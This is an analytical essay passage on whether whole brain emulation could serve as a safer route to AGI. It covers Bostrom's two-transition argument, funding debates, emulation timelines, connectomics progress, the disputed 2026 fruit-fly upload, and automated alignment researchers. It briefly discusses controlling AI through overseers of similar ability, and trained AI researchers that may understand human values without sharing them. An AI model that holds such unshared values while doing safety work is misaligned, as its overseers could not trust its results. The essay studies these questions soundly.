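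One reader asked whether the argument from timelines also counts against accelerating de novo AI. A representative of the Institute agreed that it does, and said that earlier papers had recommended against it. He also agreed that the argument did not rule out supporting particular topics within emulation research. The tiebreaker therefore counts against hurrying any route to advanced AI, and doesn't help decide whether emulation is a better route than the others. It is also much weaker if de novo AI will arrive soon anyway, because brain research can then do little to change the date.

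Another reader doubted that neuromorphic AI would come first, arguing that knowing how neurons work might leave engineers about as far from intelligence as knowing how transistors work. A third replied that evolution has already adapted neurons for intelligence and provided a working example of how to connect them. Some parts of the brain are also simpler than others, so people will probably simulate those parts well before they can simulate a whole brain. The reply is persuasive about the order in which useful pieces will arrive, but it does not show that any one of them would be enough for AGI.

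### Bostrom's two transitions

Bostrom gave the question its most systematic treatment in chapter 14 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, he thought faster hardware was probably bad on balance because it would bring machine intelligence sooner, make brute-force methods easier, and give small, less careful projects a better chance. On Bostrom's analysis, then, a cautious funder should not try to speed up hardware, which is also the input Salamon thought hardest to speed up.

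Bostrom was sceptical of several supposed advantages of emulation. People understand how human minds behave, but not how modified ones do, and engineers can design an AI to be understandable. An emulation may need to be a more faithful copy of a brain to inherit human values than to do useful work, and human nature may not be a desirable model anyway. Emulation might bring a slower and more controllable takeoff, but a slower takeoff is also more likely to result in many competing powers, which he considered a disadvantage.

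His most important point is that emulation adds a transition. De novo AI will eventually be more powerful than any emulation, so people who get through the arrival of emulations will still face the arrival of AI. If a is the chance of getting safely through the first transition, b the chance of then getting safely through the second, and c the chance of surviving de novo AI without emulations, going through emulation is better only if

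a × b > c

Suppose c is 50% and emulated researchers would raise the chance of handling AI safely to 60%. The arrival of emulations must then have at least an 83% chance of going safely to break even.

Bostrom saw several reasons why b might be higher than c. An AI would cause a less sudden change in a world already full of fast digital minds. Controlling it should be easier if its overseers are closer to it in ability. And the group that led in emulation might extend its lead and develop AI with little interference. He concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk from the first transition, but that its effect on the combined risk from both transitions was unclear.

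Eth accepts that there will be two transitions but is more hopeful about b. Emulations of unusually able and ethical people would be the researchers we would want working on AI, and if they could not make it safe, ordinary humans would be even less likely to succeed. This argument is a good reason to think b exceeds c, but it doesn't address a. It also depends on who gets copied, and Eth acknowledges that a competitive market would select emulations for profit.

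According to Eth, Bostrom also thought that even someone who considers emulation safer than de novo AI might do better to promote de novo AI, to avoid getting neuromorphic AI. In an article from the same year, Bostrom predicted that work on emulation would probably lead first to neuromorphic AI, then to crude copies with distorted, roughly human minds, and only later to copies that kept a person's beliefs and personality.

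The guide lists views that would make promoting emulation more attractive. They include pessimism about whether ordinary humans can solve the problem of controlling AI, and relatively little worry about neuromorphic AI, a second transition or a world of competing powers. Two others are a preference for superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late, and an expectation that emulation and AI will arrive at about the same time. The expected timing matters because a modest push can change which comes first only if the two would arrive close together. If AI is easy, it will probably come first whatever funders do, and if it is very hard, emulation may come first without their help.

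Anyone who gives weight only to people already alive may also want advanced technology soon because it might save those people from dying of old age. This is a reason to hurry towards superintelligence by any route, so it does not favour emulation in particular.

### New money, and a project that stops halfway

Interest in speeding up emulation revived as people began to expect AGI sooner. Foresight Institute (2023), a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, held a workshop on whether a concerted effort could bring emulation forward, so that trustworthy software minds would be present when more dangerous AI arrived. The organisers said this would work only if AGI is not extremely close, a concerted effort can speed up emulation significantly, and the faster pace does not create other risks. Yudkowsky's objection is that the last condition fails.

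Foresight Institute's page for *Foresight’s 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025) describes $5 million a year in grants for brain technology that might make AI safer. It also describes a $1 million prize for progress on low-fidelity emulations, which Yudkowsky and Shulman had thought of as a hazard. The organisers say that recent AI has opened new routes for brain research. In 2011, Salamon had raised the similar possibility that a partly controlled AGI could help create emulations, which would then build a more sophisticated AGI. This could shorten the wait for emulations, but the people in charge would already need enough control over the first AGI to trust its work.

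In 2026 an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum generalized the spillover objection. Its author, a former contributor to AI alignment theory who disclaimed any expertise in neuroscience, thought a true emulation would be very helpful. But the author argued that while solving nearly all of the problems would be great, solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad. On this view, an emulation project would do harm until it fully succeeded, and most projects would never get that far.

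The argument depends on partial brain emulations, which the author defines broadly enough that an accurate long-term model of one neuron could count, as could the tools for making it. Researchers will produce many of these before a whole emulation, because some parts of the brain are much easier to scan and model than others. Weak partial results would mean that a whole emulation is still far off, while AI developers will combine powerful ones with everything else they know. The author compares this with AI safety research, which in the author's view has sped up AI without showing anyone how to make AGI safe.

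The essay also objects to several proposals for avoiding the problem. A team could use machine learning to fill the gaps in its knowledge of the brain, but the result might behave like a person for thirty seconds and then drift into alien behavior. A team could leave out the slow chemical and structural changes by which neurons learn, but its emulation could not form new concepts or lasting memories. One large, secret project might keep its partial results to itself, though the author doubts that it could prevent leaks for the many years required. A team could try to copy the brain without understanding it, but it would still have invented a way to copy a useful piece of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

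The weakest step in the argument is the one from partial results to more dangerous AI. The author doesn't claim strongly that AI has gained much from neuroscience so far, and attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress. That may be right, but it means there is little past evidence for the prediction. As a sign of demand, the author cites Flourish, a company reportedly funded with $500 million, where a neuroscientist hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm". If Flourish succeeds, it will show that AI can benefit from brain research. The author concedes that this success might also weaken the case against an emulation project, which would then have fewer dangerous discoveries left to make.

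Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, agreed about projects that aim at a true human emulation. But he thought the essay grouped together kinds of research with very different effects, and he defended connectomics, the mapping of neurons and their connections. He thinks the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex learns. In his view, the cortex uses a fairly uniform learning method throughout, so laboratories can already study that method in small samples, and a map of the whole brain would add little.

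Human drives such as loneliness and compassion depend on other regions, where Byrnes expects to find a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own job. He estimates that scientists carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, characterising 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A complete map could show researchers which groups to study first, and might help them give an AI something like human kindness. AI developers do not need this knowledge to make a system more capable, so they are unlikely to discover it on their own.

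The essay's author remained wary because people have often justified risky AI research by promising a large gain in safety for a small loss of time, and funders have been bad at telling which promises were sound. Byrnes answered that this history justifies a strong but not absolute reluctance to do anything that might speed up AI. The author hopes that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay AGI considerably, while Byrnes thinks such a long delay is extremely unlikely and wants alignment research to continue in the meantime.

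The author admitted being much less sure about connectomics than about projects aimed at emulation, partly because a map alone would not produce an emulation. Byrnes's case for connectomics doesn't depend on producing one, because he values the maps for what designers of other kinds of AI could learn from them. A funder could therefore accept his whole case and still not fund whole brain emulation.

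## Whether emulation could arrive before other AI

### What people expected

Emulations can only serve as a platform for safe AGI if they arrive before other AI. In 2008 there seemed to be some chance of this. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had a well-defined goal that engineers might reach by extending existing technology, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far away AI was. Shulman took their estimates to mean that emulation would be feasible by about the middle of the century.

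A critic in the forum discussions of 2010 thought engineered AI was much more likely to come first, just as few people kept trying to copy birds once they had working planes, so it hardly mattered whether emulation was safer. A defender of emulation replied that AI research was still very primitive, and that emulation could be the better route to pursue even if it was unlikely to win. The claim about AI research is now badly out of date. The argument for pursuing emulation anyway is logically sound, but it requires somebody to hold back the faster technology.

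Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used guesses about the technology to estimate a range of dates for the arrival of emulation. In the model, emulation again becomes possible only once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

Sandberg simulated 100,000 possible futures. Each simulation randomly drew the level of detail an emulation needs, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a curve for the price of computing, and a date within thirty years when serious scanning research begins. He assumed scanning would then take about ten years, give or take ten. He used a much wider spread for neuroscience because he saw no way to tell in advance how hard it would be.

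Assuming emulation is possible, the median date was 2064, with half of the dates between 2053 and 2080 and only 2.4% before 2040. An earlier version of the model, which used different historical data on computing, gave a median of 2059 and a 10% chance before 2040. The change of data also shifted the main bottleneck from neuroscience, which was the last requirement to be met in 51% of the earlier runs, to hardware, which was last in 56% of the later ones.

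*Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a post on Overcoming Bias, objected that in Sandberg's model the price of computing reaches a permanent floor by about 2040. Sandberg added a version without the floor and reported that the results did not change drastically. He also warned that the model mostly combines his own guesses.

The bottleneck affects safety as well as timing. If hardware comes last, the first project will have barely enough computing power to run one emulation at human speed, so it won't get the centuries of extra thinking time that Salamon describes. If neuroscience comes last, computers will already be cheap, and the project could run a great many emulations or very fast ones.

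### Where emulation stands

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys progress since the Roadmap and estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

Complete connectomes exist only for very small animals. Neuroscientists have mapped about ten *C. elegans* worms and several fruit flies, and are still correcting their maps of young zebrafish. A map published in *Nature* in June 2026 covers the fly's entire nervous system and traces how it interacts with the rest of the body, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far, in *A connectomics milestone*.

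| Animal | Neurons | Largest map that shows individual synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | Whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, about a millionth of the brain |

A person has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly. Even in the table's human sample, researchers have fully corrected only 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons.

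An emulation also needs more than a wiring diagram. Biologists published the connectome of the worm C. elegans in 1986, and forty years later nobody can faithfully emulate it. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how each one responds to its inputs, how hormones and other chemicals alter it, or how its connections change with experience.

Recordings from living animals could fill some of these gaps, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best attempts cover about half of the worm's neurons and 80% of a young zebrafish's brain. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) listed tiny probes for gathering such data as one of the two greatest uncertainties. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of mammal brains to stay very incomplete for the foreseeable future. They propose to learn from small animals how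 a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, and then apply those rules to larger brains, but nobody knows whether this will work.

The failure to emulate the worm is weaker evidence against emulation than it looks, because worms are unusually hard to record. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and that its body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. But he also says that no existing model of any brain has all the parts he considers essential: wiring, accurate activity, hormones and other modulating systems, and connections that change with use.

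Computing power is a smaller obstacle than data. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120th of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. But the researchers had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and the scan was far too coarse to show single cells.

The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 per neuron in recent projects on small animals. For a whole connectome to cost $1 billion, the price would have to fall to about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that correcting a mouse connectome by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now expects the whole mouse connectome to cost between $100 million and a few hundred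 million. Researchers can expand brain tissue enough to see its synapses with ordinary microscopes, and new software reduces the amount of human correction by a factor of about 80.

Schons guesses that if researchers first succeed in emulating a small animal, a convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion in the 2030s, and a human one tens of billions by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. He extrapolates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at present prices.

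Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. This is a serious problem for Shulman's argument whenever emulation arrives, because a generic emulation isn't a copy of any one person whose record could justify trusting it. Low-fidelity emulations may have existed for years by the time anybody can emulate a particular person.

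### The fruit fly of March 2026

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself, and eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) claimed "91% behavior accuracy" from a map of the connections between neurons, connection strengths estimated from synapse counts, a record of which neurons excite or inhibit others, and a very simple model of how a neuron fires.

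The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), came out two days later. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts what the virtual body senses into activity in selected sensory neurons, runs the brain model, and reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. It then passes those commands to the body model, whose movement changes what the fly senses next.

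The wiring of about 140,000 neurons came from a real fly, but most of the rest of the simulation did not come from that animal. Eon's team took the body from NeuroMechFly, an existing physical model with 87 joints, and the leg movements from controllers that other researchers had trained to imitate walking flies. The team chose by hand how strongly the brain's commands should affect the body, and used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry such commands. The visual activity in the video had little effect on what the simulated fly did, and the simulated fly could not learn.

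The brain model therefore did much less than the video suggests. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command to walk into coordinated steps, and Eon simulated none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the connectome and made the fly groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar, and otherwise walk forward.

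Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, demonstrated the problem by connecting a worm's connectome to a fly's body. They fed signals from the body's 148 sensors into the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, then trained an artificial neural network to convert the worm's motor neuron activity into leg movements. The fly's body walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. The researchers argue that a randomly wired network would have done as well as the worm's brain, because all the learning took place in the artificial network.

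By the Roadmap's definition such a system is a simulation at best, because only its output rule makes the behaviour look right.

Eon's method differed slightly. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to join the parts, but Eon's own account describes ready-made controllers and hand-chosen settings. Neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told the magazine that any random network might produce a walking fly if connected to the same body in this way. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, accepted that the fly was not a full copy and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. A critic told The Verge that Eon had still not explained the 91% figure.

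Shiu's earlier model of the fly brain is better evidence for emulation than the video. He and colleagues published it in 2024, before it had a body. When they stimulated its taste neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, though they had silenced most of the virtual brain. Wiring evidently carries much information about what a brain does. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation research, wants tests like this, which compare a model's internal activity with known biological patterns.

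The same difficulty would affect human emulations. Salamon proposed to test them by observing their behaviour, but a machine fitted to someone's behaviour could pass many tests without sharing that person's reasons for behaving well. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent one, whereas a true emulation would either remember the event or report that it could not.

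### Emulation after AGI

De novo AI is much further along than whole brain emulation. A leading language model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, at the prices quoted in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, while Eon's virtual fly cannot form a lasting memory.

That analysis predicts AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, and considers it very unlikely that anyone will have scanned a human brain by then. AGI could speed up emulation by tracing neurons and designing experiments, but it could not remove the slow physical steps, such as the one to three months that lab-grown neurons need to mature.

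The author allows three to twelve months to learn how neurons respond and change, two to four months to test the method on a mouse, and two to four months to scan a person. Each stage mostly has to wait for the one before. Even if everything works the first time, this would take at least half a year, and the author thinks more than a year is realistic. Small errors in the rules by which neurons change could affect the copy like a drug, leaving it in effect drunk or insane.

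The first emulations would also be slow. A computer has to update each neuron about 10,000 times per second of brain time, or once every 100 microseconds. To run N times faster than a human, it has only

100/N microseconds

for each update. The author's central estimate is that one emulation would need 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold the details of its synapses in memory. Calculating the neurons' behaviour would take those chips about 11 microseconds per update. At five times human speed they have 20 microseconds, which leaves some time to exchange signals. At ten times human speed they have only 10, which is too few.

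Such an emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour to run. Even at five times human speed, the equivalent of an hour of human thinking would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional.

If these figures are right, the argument from extra thinking time is much weaker. A four-year lead would give an emulated researcher 20 subjective years, not the 400 or 4,000 that Salamon described. If safe design took an extra 200 subjective years, the leading project would need a 40-year lead.

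But the figures are based on chips of the 2020s and a fairly detailed model of each neuron. The author cites an estimate that the brain's thinking might need about a thousandth of the computing power of a detailed simulation, and could not work out how far engineers might compress an emulation without losing the person. The hardware calculations come from appendices that the author says are mostly the work of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Five times human speed may be a fair guess for emulations built soon after AGI, but it is a poor guide to the speed of those built decades later, though those would have to compete with later AI.

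### If the world holds AI back

The author thinks emulations might still matter in one situation. If governments recognised the danger and imposed a global moratorium on further AI development, there might be time to build and use emulations. Money spent now would help if it made emulations ready just before the moratorium collapsed.

Suppose that the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, that emulations take T months to build, and that earlier spending saves Δ of those months. The chance that the saving makes the difference is roughly

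hΔ × e^(−hT)

This is largest when h is 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). The author guesses that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months out of 12, which gives at most 0.9%. Since the timing is unlikely to be ideal, the author uses 0.3%.

The author then gives a 10% chance each to emulations being useful in principle and to the political situation permitting a moratorium. If both hold, the author assumes that having emulations in time would cut existential risk by ten percentage points. All the estimates together imply that $100 million would reduce the risk by about 0.0003 percentage points, or three chances in a million. The author thinks a grant of $10 million might be worthwhile, because the first dollars save the most time. On the author's figures, spillover would bring AI forward by only about a day, so the danger described in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net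 harmful* would be very small.

The two 10% figures are guesses, and changing them to 50% and 30% would make the answer fifteen times as large. The calculation also assumes that AI will be powerful enough to help build emulations within a year, which would make most earlier research obsolete. A moratorium might stop AI before that point, in which case emulations would take much longer to build, but earlier research would also save more time.

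The best case depends on the proportion of the wait that earlier spending saves. In an invented example, saving one year out of twenty would raise the best case from 0.9% to 1.8%, but this requires a moratorium with an expected life of about twenty years. If governments could keep a moratorium in place indefinitely, there would be no hurry to build emulations.

The analysis attracted little discussion. One LessWrong commenter agreed with it and noted that almost nobody was reading it. Others have also become more doubtful about emulation. Saad, who co-wrote the paper about Emma, once thought emulations might help with alignment but is now pessimistic, partly because they seem very unlikely to arrive in time. Schons took up the subject mainly to reduce the dangers of AI, but is now less confident that emulation would reduce them, because AI is developing so quickly.

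Andregg remains hopeful, but for a different reason. He assumes that superintelligence is coming and wants people to upload themselves so that they can keep up with it. Emulation would not have to come first for that, but emulations would have to be much faster and cheaper than the ones in the 2026 analysis.

### AI researchers instead of emulated ones

AI systems of roughly human ability are now another candidate for the safety research that emulations might do. AI developers hope these systems can do much of that research before anyone builds far stronger ones. OpenAI announced such a plan in 2023, when it set out to build an automated alignment researcher.

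This keeps most of the platform idea. AI systems that do research can work quickly and in large numbers, and their developers can save them, test many copies, and restart them from the same state, as Shulman proposed to do with emulations. Developers still need a lead, because a reckless rival can use the same systems to build stronger AI sooner.

But these systems do not inherit a particular person's values. Their dispositions come from training, which developers cannot yet control reliably, so developers need some assurance about the systems before the systems finish the research that might provide it. The 2026 analysis treats this as a small loss because language models have learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and developers can examine a model's internal workings more easily than a brain's. Easier examination is a real advantage, but a model can understand what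 people value without sharing those values.

The plan therefore depends more on people's ability to check the work. If they can test a result directly, it may not matter much who produced it. A faithful copy of a trusted person would still have an advantage when they have to rely on the researcher's judgement, for example about whether a new system is safe to run. But such a copy is unlikely to exist by the time people have to make that decision.

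Shulman thought in 2010 that emulation probably would not come first, and developments since then have borne out his forecast. He does not seem to have revisited the argument in a later interview or paper, or said whether AI systems could take the place of emulated researchers.
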